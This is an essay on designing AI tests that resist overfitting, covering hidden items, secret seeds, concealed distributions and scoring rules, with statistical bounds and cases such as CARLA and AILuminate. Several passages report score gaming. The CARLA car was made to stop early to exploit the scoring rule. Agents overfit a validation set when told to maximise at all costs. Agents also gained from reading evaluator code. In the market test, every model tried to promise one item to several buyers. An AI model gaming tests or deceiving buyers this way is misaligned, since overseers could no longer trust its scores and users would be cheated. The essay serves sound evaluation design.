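# What must be kept secret in a test: the items, the generator or the distribution

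## The three things a test can hide

A test of an AI system uses a limited number of cases to represent a much larger range of situations. If a driving program copes with a few hundred simulated junctions, its buyers will expect it to cope with the junctions of a real city. The developer wants the system to score well, and one who knows what the test contains can prepare it for that and little else. Tuning to the test means changing a system so that its test score rises more than its performance in real use. The problem is older than AI. Teachers drill pupils on past papers, banks study how their supervisors' stress tests work, and some carmakers have sold engines that ran clean mainly during emissions tests.

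The usual defence is for the evaluator (whoever sets, runs and scores the test) to keep part of the test secret. That part can be the individual test cases, the procedure that generates them, or their distribution, meaning how often each kind of case appears. The choice matters because outsiders cannot check the hidden part, and somebody has to guard it for as long as the test is in use.

All of this can happen without cheating. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, a 2011 paper on testing programs that learn by trial and error, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues model the developer as purely self-interested, though they think real bias is mostly unintentional. They want tests that even a selfish developer could not manipulate, so that an honest one could stop worrying about unconscious bias. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity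 of language-model benchmarks, describes how researchers acting in good faith overfit to a popular benchmark. As they work to improve their results, the techniques that do well on it survive, and over time these come to suit that benchmark in particular.

### A simulated marketplace

A company might want to release trading agents, which are programs that buy and sell second-hand goods for their users without asking about every step. Before release, an evaluator tests the agents in a simulated market. An item is one concrete test case, in this example one simulated trading day, including the sellers and their stock, the buyers and their budgets, and the day's events. Most days are calm. Some bring a demand shock, when buyers suddenly want far more of one product than usual. A few bring a selling cascade, in which falling prices frighten sellers into selling, which pushes prices down further.

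The evaluator creates such days with a generator, a procedure (usually a program with adjustable parameters) that produces items. The parameters set how many traders there are, how widely prices vary and how likely a cascade is, and random numbers determine the rest. A seed is the number that determines which items the generator produces in a given run. The same program with the same parameters and seed produces the same days every time.

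The test distribution is the probability that each possible day appears in the test. The target distribution is how often the agents will meet each kind of day in the real market. The evaluator controls the test distribution but has to estimate the target distribution, perhaps from old trading records, and may get it wrong.

*Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) describes a test as a pair ⟨Θ, P⟩, where Θ is a set of possible problems and P is a probability distribution over that set. In the marketplace, Θ contains every day that the program could build and P gives the chance of each.

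*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of roughly this kind, a simulated market from Microsoft in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. Its generator first makes a set of products, each with an average price and a spread around it. It then makes customers, each of whom wants one to three products and one or two amenities such as outdoor seating. Finally, it makes several candidate businesses for each customer. It starts with what the customer wants, adds other products as distractors and draws prices at random, so that only some of the candidates meet every requirement.

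Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a market in *BazaarBench* where every agent can both buy and sell, which is closer to the case here. They ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days. They then gave the model under test control of 20 agents in a copy of each saved market and let trading continue for another week. All five models tested tried to promise the same article to more than one buyer, even under ordinary instructions.

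### Hiding one part and publishing another

Wang and colleagues hide nothing. They released the simulator, the saved markets and the evaluation code, so developers can replay the test's starting points as often as they like. Other evaluators publish only some parts of their tests, and they differ in which parts they hide.

One arrangement is a public generator with a secret seed. The marketplace evaluator would publish the whole program, including its settings, and keep secret only the seed, the number that produces the official test days. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) does this to test AI agents on electrical engineering problems. Its program takes a public problem and redraws its numbers (network parameters, weather, load, the location of a fault) under a private seed. It accepts the new version only if a reference solver can still solve it, the scoring program confirms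 that the solution is feasible, and no small change to that solution scores higher. Anyone can read how the program generates the hidden problems without learning any of them, so Trashchenkov calls the hidden part "auditable in mechanism and private in content". Trashchenkov also withholds the agents' individual answers and scores on hidden cases, because those would reveal the cases.

The seed has to be hard to guess. If the official seed is 7, a developer with the public program can build the days for every seed from 1 to 1,000 and train on all of them. A new seed may also leave much of the material unchanged. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work in teams, publishes its generators and three seeds but holds other seeds back. In 72% of the held-out workspaces (the sets of files an agent works on), every file differed from its public counterpart, but the average overlap between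 held-out and public workspaces was still 0.71, where 1 means identical. According to the paper, new seeds make it harder to memorise exact values but don't remove a looser familiarity with the material.

The evaluator can also do the reverse, publishing a few sample days and keeping the program secret. Developers then see what a test day looks like but have no program for making more. AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots from the industry body MLCommons, comes close to this. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts each, one for practice and one for the official test, both drawn at random from the same pool. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can ask for the rest. The official test is a hidden set, a fixed collection of items that the evaluator withholds from developers. The generator here is mostly three outside suppliers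 and their instructions, which a developer cannot download and run.

In a third arrangement, the program is public but its parameter weights are secret. Anyone can see that the simulator can produce cascades, but outsiders don't know how often the official test contains one. The nearest real example is the leaderboard of CARLA, an open driving simulator. According to CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1*, developers can download the simulator, the types of traffic scenario and 130 ready-made routes. The routes for the official evaluation are secret, as are the choice of scenarios along them and the parameters of each scenario.

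### What a developer can do with each piece

A developer who knows the items can memorise the answers. If the developer knows that phone prices will collapse at three o'clock on the fourth test day, the agent can be programmed to sell its phones at two, without any skill at trading. Whiteson and colleagues give the extreme case in both of their papers. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, a program must learn to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Researchers have long known the best way to do this, so a "learning algorithm" that follows their solution from the first attempt would beat every program that actually learns, but would fail at almost anything else.

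A developer who has the generator can produce unlimited training data. Keeping the seed secret still prevents the developer from memorising the test, at least if the generator can produce far more days than anyone could store. But the developer can try out design choices on a million practice days and keep whatever works. Whiteson and colleagues worried that in their own field, where simulators are usually public, a developer who has done enough tuning may have little uncertainty left when the test begins.

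The program's code also reveals patterns in what it generates. In Magentic Marketplace, the smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses and the larger has 100 and 300, so the program builds three businesses around each customer's order. A developer who noticed this could tell a shopping agent to stop looking once it has found three sellers with the right menu. That would save effort in the test with little downside, but restaurants in real cities aren't arranged that way.

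A developer who knows the distribution can tell where to concentrate effort. If cascades are rare in the test, a team with a month to spare will score higher by improving the agent's behaviour on calm days than by teaching it to survive a cascade, because surviving cascades would barely change the average score.

Publishing the generator usually reveals the distribution too, because anyone with the full program can run it ten thousand times and count the cascades. If the parameter weights stay secret, however, the public code shows only which days are possible, not how often they occur.

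Hiding the generator does not hide the distribution, because developers can estimate it from samples or from earlier rounds of the test. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024), by a team that placed second in the 2024 CARLA contest, charts how often each type of scenario occurs along the public routes. If the secret routes resemble the public ones, the chart also roughly describes the secret test. Developers tested on AILuminate don't need to count, since Ghosh and colleagues state that the official set has 1,000 prompts in each of its 12 hazard categories. Small samples can miss rare events that matter to safety testers. For example, thirty sample days will more often than not contain no example of an event that happens one day in fifty. But these gaps close as rounds accumulate. Whiteson and colleagues observed in 2009 that researchers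 learn more about the distribution P the longer they work with a benchmark, and they doubted that anyone could control this knowledge.

Developers of language models can also use vaguer knowledge of a test, without knowing its items or the program that generates them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on the test data, which everyone regards as a violation, from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the kind of test. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions to a model's training data because the well-known tests are multiple choice, without having seen any test item. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it can still distort comparisons between models.

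### The scoring rule

An evaluator can also hide a fourth thing, separate from the other three: the scoring rule, which turns a system's behaviour on an item into a score. The marketplace evaluator could publish every test day and keep the scoring rule secret, or publish the rule and hide the days.

Magentic Marketplace's published rule sets a customer's utility from a purchase at V × F − P, where P is the price paid, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is the value of having the need met. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the products the customer wants. Suppose an agent is unsure whether a restaurant has outdoor seating and puts the chance that the purchase meets every requirement at p. Its expected utility from buying is pV − P, which at an average price is positive only if p is above one half. A developer who knows the rule can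 build that threshold into the agent, but the right threshold for a real customer depends on how hungry they are.

The CARLA leaderboard shows how much a developer can gain from knowing the scoring rule alone. Until 2025 its driving score was the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score, which began at 1 and shrank by a fixed factor with every infraction. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction that the car drives, and I the average factor by which infractions multiply the score per kilometre driven. The expected score is then roughly 100 · x · I^(xL). Because x grows linearly with distance while I^(xL) decays exponentially, the score peaks at x = −1/(L ln I). Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated L at 10.3 and I at 0.43 for their own system, so its expected score was highest if it stopped after about 12% of the route.

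Zimmerlin and colleagues therefore made the car stop after about a kilometre. On public routes in a town that the system had not trained on, this cut route completion from 50% to 11% but raised the driving score from 1.08 to 3.73. The car drove no better, and the trick required no knowledge of any secret route. They reported the flaw themselves and proposed a repair. The CARLA team acknowledged that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop. In March 2025 it replaced the exponential penalty with a linear one but left the routes and scenarios unchanged.

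CARLA fixed its rule and kept it public, which seems the better course when the evaluator can write down what good behaviour is. That is harder for AILuminate, which uses a group of language models to judge whether a chatbot's replies are unsafe, because nobody can list in advance the mistakes such judges will make. MLCommons publishes the standard for judging and the thresholds for each grade, but keeps the exact models and the method of combining their verdicts confidential. A developer with a copy of the judges could use them to block every reply they would mark down, and so earn a perfect score for a chatbot that still gave unsafe replies that the judges missed.

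### Fitting and overfitting

Specialisation is not a fault in itself. A trading agent whose users only ever sell phones is no worse for being useless at auctioning racehorses. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting from overfitting. Fitting specialises a system to the target distribution at the expense of situations outside it, which they regard as always desirable. Overfitting specialises the system to the test at the expense of the target distribution, which is always undesirable.

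The same work by a developer can be either appropriate fitting or overfitting. Suppose the published test contains few cascades, and the developer neglects them. If cascades are just as rare in the real market, and the scoring rule penalizes a bad one by as much as users would lose, the neglect is appropriate and users have no reason to complain. If real cascades are more common than the evaluator guessed, the same decision is overfitting. Whiteson and colleagues call this kind uncertainty overfitting, which means tuning to a published test distribution that only approximates the target distribution. The test score is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

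Whether a test can safely be public therefore depends on how closely it matches the job and on what developers know about it. For each combination of published and hidden parts, we need to determine from theory, experiment and the history of real tests whether a developer who knows the published parts can raise the score without improving equally on the target distribution.

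## Statistical theory: what hidden and freshly drawn items can prove

If an evaluator tests a trading agent on simulated days drawn after the developer has finished it, the average score is an unbiased estimate of the agent's performance on the test distribution. This holds however the developer trained the agent, even if they had the generator for a year and tuned the agent only to it. The proof is short, and most of the practical difficulty is in meeting its conditions.

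### The fresh-draw guarantee

Let s(x) be the agent's score on day x, from 0 to 1. In a pass-or-fail test, it is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Let μ be the average of s(x) over every day the generator can produce, with each day weighted by its probability. The evaluator wants to know μ but can only run n days. If the evaluator draws those days independently from the test distribution, each score has expected value μ, so their average does too. This is true however the agent was trained, unless the developer knew which days were coming. In that case, the agent was built with those days in mind, and its expected score on them may be higher than μ.

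Hoeffding's bound limits how far the average can stray by bad luck:

Pr(|average − μ| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

A margin of 3 points at 95% confidence means ε is 0.03 and the right-hand side is 0.05, so n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.03²), or about 2,050 pass-or-fail days. A margin of 1 point requires nine times as many, about 18,400. The bound is conservative because it holds for every possible agent, and in practice about half as many days would be enough.

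The same days can be used to test many agents, provided that all the agents were finished before the days were drawn. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning contests, gives the bound for k systems as 2k·exp(−2nε²). Testing a hundred agents to within 3 points therefore takes about 4,600 days, a little more than twice the number for one agent.

The draws have to be independent. If the evaluator runs one simulated market for 2,050 days in a row, each day's prices and sellers' behavior depend on the day before, so the run may contain much less information than 2,050 separate markets would.

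### Freezing, seeds and single attempts

The first condition is freezing the system under test before anyone draws or reveals the items. US bank supervisors do something similar by running stress tests on balance sheets from before the scenario's publication. For software, a checksum is enough. This is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

*FLMNet* (2026), a paper on predicting which advertisements people will click, describes a strict version that researchers can apply to themselves. Before reading any test data, they commit to a list of every model they will report, with its checksum, and write down how they will interpret the result, including one in the wrong direction. A program then checks that each model still gets the validation score recorded during training, writes a receipt, and only then computes the test score. It will not run the same model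 twice, even after a crash.

The second condition is that developers cannot predict the seed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) lists predictable seeds, ordering and templates among the ways an AI agent can infer information that a test was supposed to hide.

The annual contest for SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied, does this without any secrets. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) set out the rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*. The library of problems and the script that selects from it are both public. Each team submits a whole number with its solver. To get the seed, the organisers add these numbers together after the deadline, then add a hundred times the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index on a later day. In 2025 SMT-COMP closed submissions on June 27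 and took the index value on June 30. Nobody could know the seed while teams could still change their solvers, and the organisers couldn't pick one that favoured a particular team.

This draw is a fair sample only of the library, which the teams have had plenty of time to study. In any category with 300 problems or fewer, the contest uses all of them, so the teams know in advance which problems will appear. Winterer and colleagues also scramble the problems slightly, so a solver can't recognise one by its surface features.

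Some evaluators would rather choose the seed themselves and keep it private until the test is over. They can do this with a cryptographic commitment:

1. The evaluator picks a seed and a long random string, and feeds both into a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a short fingerprint.
2. The evaluator publishes the fingerprint, and the developers freeze their systems.
3. The evaluator generates the test days from the seed and runs the test.
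4. The evaluator publishes the seed and the string. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint, run the generator and check that it produces the same days.

Nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from such a fingerprint, or to find a second input that gives the same one. Developers therefore cannot learn the seed early, and the evaluator cannot swap it later. Seeds are often small numbers, so without the random string a developer could hash every seed from one to a billion and look for a match.

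A commitment doesn't prove that the evaluator chose the seed at random. An evaluator with early access to agent A could try ten thousand seeds and commit to the one on which A does best. To prevent this, the evaluator can commit first and then mix in a public random number that did not exist when it committed, like the stock index. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) traces this idea to older procedures. Election auditors, for example, fix the list of ballots before publicly drawing the ones to inspect. The paper also describes TRUCE, a system for private benchmarks in which the evaluator commits to every hidden item and then opens only those that an auditor picks at random. This lets outsiders check the quality of a hidden set without seeing all of it.

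The third condition is that only one attempt counts. Suppose a developer trains twenty agents that each pass 80% of days, tests each on its own 2,050 fresh days and publishes the best score. Each score is unbiased, but the best of the twenty will on average be about 1.6 points too high. Companies have done much the same on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, by trying several private versions of a chatbot and publishing one. An evaluator can allow several attempts if all the results are published, or can use Blum and Hardt's k to correct for the number of attempts, but neither method works if the developer hides the failures.

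### Generators that run out of days

A secret seed protects very little if the generator can produce only a few different days. Suppose it can produce N equally likely days and the developer runs it m times for practice. The chance that a particular day never comes up is (1 − 1/N)^m, which is close to exp(−m/N). With 10,000 possible days and 50,000 practice runs, this is exp(−5), or 0.7%, so the developer has seen all but about 67 of the days. An agent that stored a good plan for every practice day would pass more than 99% of a fresh test, whatever the seed. If the generator could produce a trillion different days, the same 50,000 runs would leave practically all of them unseen.

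Rare days stay unseen for longer than common ones. A day with a probability of 1 in 50,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 50,000 practice runs. An agent that memorises is therefore weakest on rare days, which barely affect its average score.

N is easy to overestimate. A generator that sets prices to the penny can produce an enormous number of different days, but if the best plan depends only on which of forty templates a day came from, the developer needs only forty plans. The overlapping workspaces of *TeamBench* are a mild case of this.

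The fresh-draw guarantee also holds for the memorising agent, which does pass 99% of what the generator produces. Whether that is good enough depends on the job. A program that converts airport codes into city names should store every code. If the agent's users would only ever meet those same 10,000 days, its stored plans would make it competent too. Memorising is a fault when the items are meant to represent a wider range of cases. Real markets don't repeat a day exactly, so an agent that can only look up stored days would have no plan to use in real trading.

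### Fresh days from the wrong distribution

Even with a large generator, a secret seed and a frozen agent, the guarantee applies only to the test distribution, while users care about the target distribution. Suppose the evaluator of the marketplace has badly misjudged how often selling cascades occur, and two agents enter the test.

| | Share of test days | Share of real days | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
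|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm days | 0.6 | 0.5 | 99% | 92% |
| Demand shocks | 0.3 | 0.2 | 97% | 90% |
| Selling cascades | 0.1 | 0.3 | 30% | 85% |
| **Overall, in the test** | | | **0.915** | **0.907** |
| **Overall, in real use** | | | **0.779** | **0.895** |

Agent A's test score is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.915, slightly higher than B's. With the real weights, A scores 0.779, almost 12 points below B.

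Fresh days do not correct this, and using more of them makes it worse. If each agent gets its own 2,050 days, chance can still reverse the gap of 0.8 points, and A wins about four times in five. With 200,000 days each, A wins practically every time, so the evaluator is nearly certain to recommend the wrong agent.

A is 7 points better than B on calm days and on days with demand shocks, but 55 points worse in cascades. If c is the share of days with a cascade, A's lead is 0.07(1 − c) − 0.55c, which is positive only while c is below about 11.3%. The evaluator's guess of 10% was just under that threshold. A guess of 12% would have given the right winner, though still far from the true 30%.

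If an agent does as well on each kind of day in reality as in the test, its overall score can change by at most half the sum of the differences between the two sets of weights. Here the limit is half of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 20 points. A loses 13.6 points and B only 1.2, because B does about equally well on every kind of day.

An evaluator who doubts the weights can report the three pass rates separately, so buyers can apply their own weights. A test of 2,050 days would contain about 205 cascades, enough to estimate each agent's pass rate in a cascade to within 10 points, which is much smaller than the 55-point gap between these two agents. But reporting separate rates works only for kinds of day that the generator includes and the evaluator thought to count on their own.

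### How a reused hidden set leaks

Fresh items are easy to draw with a generator, but if experts have to write or label every item, the evaluator will want to reuse the same hidden set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Most benchmarks and contests instead return a score after every submission, and each score contains some information about the hidden items.

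*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show how much reusing a hidden set can inflate a score. The simulation had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label assigned at random with even odds, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation held up on the hidden set, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the hidden set was over 63%. This procedure is common, and each check looks harmless on its own, but the score was inflated because the analyst used the same hidden set to choose the attributes and to grade the classifier.

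Dwork and colleagues also give a way to calculate how many more hidden items are needed as the developer learns about the hidden set. If everything the developer has learned from it amounts to b bits (answers to b yes-or-no questions), there are at most 2^b possible histories, and so at most 2^b systems that the developer could end up submitting. Multiplying Hoeffding's bound by 2^b makes it cover all of these systems at once. With a margin of 3 points, adding about 385 items for each additional bit keeps the bound the same. A full score on a test of a few thousand pass-or-fail items can take a few thousand values, about 12 bits, so in the worst case the evaluator must add some 4,600 items for each published score, compared with 385 for announcing only whether the system passed.

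Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a procedure that reveals much less about the hidden set. The developer has the training data but can reach the hidden set only through a program. For each query, the program compares the result on the training data with the result on the hidden set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which the developer could have computed anyway. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the coin-toss simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. The simulation used looser settings than the proof requires, so the proof does not guarantee this result.

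Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests in which the organiser sees only each team's answers. The Ladder publishes a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is 1 point, a team can improve at most about a hundred times, so the feedback stays limited however often the team submits.

They tested the Ladder against an attack that anyone could carry out without data. The attacker submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept submission is slightly better than chance on the hidden items, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k submissions and n hidden items, the inflation in reported accuracy grows in proportion to √(k/n). For 4,000 hidden items, 500 random submissions should raise the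 reported accuracy to around 58%, while the true accuracy stays at 50%. In the test, the inflation grew quickly with the number of submissions under an ordinary leaderboard but remained small under the Ladder.

The Ladder is vulnerable to one person opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

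### How much leaks in practice

Real contests have leaked far less than the worst case allows. Kaggle, the largest host of such contests, splits each hidden set at random into a public part, on which teams see their scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores across 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. If teams had been fitting the public part, public scores would have risen while private scores had not. In almost every contest they rose together, even in one with more than 35,000 submissions. The best-ranked submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically under 1 point.

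Among the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, five had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues found a likely cause in each. In one, the organisers had not split the data properly at random. One public test had only 90 items. Another contest had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, so its items were far from independent. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

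One explanation is that competing systems resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) starts from two theoretical extremes. With k systems and n test items, the error is on the order of √(log k / n) if the systems are chosen without looking at the test, but can reach √(k/n) if an attacker chooses them. For 1,000 systems and 10,000 items, that is about 3 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second. The paper proves that the bounds improve greatly when the systems make mostly the same mistakes, because a thousand near-copies give a developer far fewer real choices than a thousand different systems. Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation: a developer who checks the score only to see whether the latest version clearly beats the last is in effect already following the Ladder.

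I would add Kaggle's own rules to the list.

The private part decides the prize, so a team gains nothing by fitting the public one. Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit. These contests therefore show how much information leaks when developers have little reason to extract it. They are weaker evidence about benchmarks that reward developers for the leaked score itself.

AI agents that do machine-learning research can overfit a validation set they check repeatedly. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes Claude-based agents that developed models for eight datasets while repeatedly checking a validation set. With ordinary instructions, agents that received only the Ladder's one-bit answers did at least as well as those that saw full scores. When the researchers gave the agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the result at all costs,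 validation results were more than 10% better than those on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. In a less extreme setting, *AIRA_2* (2026) reports on agents entering past Kaggle contests. Choosing their final submissions by the true test score, instead of the validation score they had been optimising, would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Reuse of the validation set explains only part of that gap, because bugs and misreported scores also inflated the validation results.

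### When the model may have seen the items

Developers of large language models often cannot promise that a test was absent from the training data, which may include much of the internet. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can still learn in that case. In the theory, the developer and the evaluator share a sample of items with correct answers, and the developer may use it in any way. The evaluator sees the model's answers on those items and has to estimate the model's score on the whole distribution.

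Talwar proves that this is possible essentially only when a small set of cases carries most of the probability. Suppose that 1,000 public items carry 40% of the probability. One model answers everything correctly. Another has memorised the 1,000 items and gets everything else wrong. Their true scores are 100% and 40%, but their answers on the public items are identical, so any method of analysing those answers must give both models the same estimate. That estimate will be at least 30 points off for one of them.

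If the 1,000 items accounted for 99% of the probability, the same two models would be at most 1 point apart, and it would hardly matter which one the evaluator had. Talwar gives the example of a chatbot in a transit agency's app. Many users will ask what a monthly pass costs, and the chatbot has to get this right even if the question appears all over the internet. Removing the question from the test because the model might have seen it would make the test worse. Similarly, in a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words, the most common 10,000 made up nearly 93% of all the words used, so an evaluator could test a program that reads text aloud on a fairly short public list.

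Talwar's evaluator uses the first part of the sample to find which cases are common enough to have turned up, by the same calculation as for the generator with 10,000 days. The second part is used to estimate how often each case occurs. Any case in the second part that was missing from the first counts as a failure, which keeps the estimate cautious. The evaluator doesn't have to know beforehand that the distribution is concentrated, because a variant of the method measures this from the sample. The variant gives upper and lower bounds on the score that are valid for any distribution but far apart if the probability is thinly spread.

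A test also needs many more items if the developer has already seen them. The number needed for a margin of α grows as 1/α² with fresh items, but roughly as k/α² with items the developer has seen, where k is the number of common cases. A thousand common cases can therefore require something like a thousand times as much data. The developer in Talwar's proof goes beyond memorising by having the model make its mistakes on cases that are more common in reality than in the shared sample, and the evaluator needs a large sample to notice.

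Real trading days hardly ever repeat, so any list of days accounts for little of the total probability. A trading agent's results on a public list therefore prove almost nothing if its developer has studied the list.

The evaluator can do better by asking the model about new inputs. If the correct answers are available, these are ordinary fresh items and Hoeffding's bound applies again. Talwar considers the harder case, where new inputs are easy to get but nobody has the answers. The evaluator can then sometimes use a self-corrector, which works out what a model should answer on one input from its answers on others.

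Parity rules are the simplest example. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and a hidden rule outputs 1 if certain positions contain an odd number of ones. For any input x and random string r, flipping x wherever r has a 1 gives a third string. Under every parity rule, the answers for r and the third string add up to the answer for x, if 1 + 1 counts as 0. The evaluator can therefore reconstruct the model's answer for x without asking about x.

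This catches a developer who has memorised the public items. Suppose the model answers those items correctly but follows a different parity rule everywhere else. It would pass both a check on the public items and a check that its behaviour is close to some parity rule. But when the evaluator reconstructs its answers on the public items from its answers elsewhere, about half will be wrong. If the reconstructed answers are right, the evaluator can then compare reconstructed and direct answers on new inputs to estimate how often the model departs from the correct rule.

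There must still be enough public items to determine the rule. If two rules fit all the known answers, a model might follow either, and Talwar proves that adding questions without answers, however many, can't show which is correct. The method also needs a mathematical identity like the one for parity. Talwar gives results for parity rules, rules that depend on only a few of the inputs, and some polynomials. Trading has no known identity of this kind. The closest current practice may be shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question, which Talwar describes as somewhat reminiscent of self-correction.

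Talwar's theory also assumes a fixed distribution and does not cover any shift between the test and real use. An evaluator who applied it perfectly to the marketplace test would still recommend agent A.

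## The argument for hiding the distribution

The marketplace evaluator guessed that a selling cascade would occur on one day in ten, which was too low. If the evaluator also publishes that estimate, a developer choosing between the two agents will submit agent A, which is slightly better on ordinary days and hopeless in a cascade. To prevent this, Whiteson and colleagues proposed in 2011 that evaluators keep the distribution secret from developers. They also proposed an alternative that needs no secrecy.

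### Open, secret and meta-generalized tests

Whiteson and colleagues start from the pair in their 2009 paper, a set of environments and a probability distribution over it. They now write the pair as G = ⟨Θ, µ⟩ and call it a generalized environment. Each environment θ is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a problem in which a program acts step by step. It specifies the possible situations, the available actions, how each action changes the situation, and the rewards. One of their examples is a contest in which a program has to hold a simulated helicopter still, adapting in flight to a wind that differs in every trial. In the marketplace, θ is one trading day.

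In the open methodology, the developer knows G, can draw any number of environments from it, and can experiment in each one without limit. The developer then submits a finished agent, and the evaluator draws a new θ from G for every trial. Tuning the agent to one particular θ doesn't help, because the developer can't predict which ones will come up. The developer can still benefit from tuning it to G as a whole. Whiteson and colleagues don't object to this if G is the target distribution, since they count it as fitting.

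For a real helicopter, though, nobody has perfect wind records. If G contains too few gusts, a developer who knows G can build an agent that hovers well in the test but crashes outdoors. This is uncertainty overfitting. The evaluator was unsure about the real winds, but the published G doesn't reflect that uncertainty, so the developer has no reason to prepare for other winds.

An agent can also do badly outside the distribution it was built for even when nobody is trying to exploit the test. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied the physics of six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They trained agents on moderate settings, then tested them on similar settings and on more extreme ones, which represented the unusual cases an agent must handle in deployment. Ordinary learning algorithms did fairly well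 on the moderate settings but worse on the extreme ones.

In the secret methodology, the evaluator hides G, gives the developer only a fixed set of tuning environments, and tests the agent on new draws from G. Because the developer knows neither the test environments nor their distribution, they have to build an agent that does well under any G that could plausibly have produced the tuning set. The evaluator hopes the real target is among those distributions.

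The meta-generalized methodology makes the evaluator's doubts public. The evaluator publishes H = ⟨Γ, τ⟩, where Γ is a set of generalized environments and τ is a probability distribution over them. Testing then proceeds in meta-trials:

1. The evaluator draws one generalized environment, Gᵢ, from H.
2. The agent faces a series of environments drawn from Gᵢ, which stays fixed throughout the meta-trial.
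3. The evaluator draws another generalized environment and repeats the process, then combines the scores.

The developer can practise on all of this. Tuning to H is fine, because an agent must cope with many different versions of G to do well on H. Whiteson and colleagues warn that this could take too many trials, in which case they think secrecy may be more practical.

### The 2011 experiment

The experiment in the same paper is about tile coding, a way for a learning program to handle continuous readings such as a car's position. The program divides the range of each reading into cells and learns a value for each cell. Memory is limited, so someone has to choose the range the cells cover.

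Whiteson and colleagues compared three families of agents. The adaptive agents began with no information about the range and stretched their cells as they encountered new values. The fixed-range agents used the smallest range that covered every environment in the experiment. The informed agents, called "cheaters" in the paper, received the exact range for each environment in advance.

The environments were variations on three standard exercises, Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World. A generator added random disturbances to the effects of the agent's actions, rescaled or distorted the readings, and chose between a fixed and a random starting position. The range of the readings therefore differed greatly between environments.

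Each family had 3,024 configurations, one for every combination of seven learning rates, nine values of a second learning parameter and 48 layouts of the cells. For each exercise, the researchers ran every configuration once in each of the same 25 tuning environments and kept the one with the best average. They then ran that agent once in each of 100 new environments. The adaptive agents beat the fixed-range agents in all three exercises and roughly matched the informed ones.

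This is good evidence for testing in varied environments. In a single environment, a designer could find the right range by trial and error, and the ability to adapt would bring no advantage. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the distribution to favour the adaptive agents, since they only wanted to show that such a test can detect adaptability. But they did not compare a hidden distribution with an open one. Every family had the same 25 tuning environments, and no second group of developers had free access to the generator. They therefore offer an argument for hiding the distribution, but no experimental evidence.

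A more recent experiment does compare hidden and open tests, though it hides a different part, the evaluator's code. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that write a program, submit it for scoring and keep improving it. One task was to write a program that filters signals. In some runs the systems could read the evaluator's code, including the scoring rule and the fixed test signals, and in others they could not.

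| Average gain from reading the evaluator's code | |
|---|---|
| Original test signals | +0.093 |
| New signals from the same families | +0.052 |
| New kinds of signal and noise | +0.009 |

Scores were mostly around 0.7, so the gain on the original signals was large, but on average almost none of it remained when the distribution changed. After reading the code, two of the three systems did slightly worse on the new kinds of signal, while the third did clearly better, perhaps because the scoring rule helped it understand the task. There were only three runs per setting, so I wouldn't rely much on the differences between systems.

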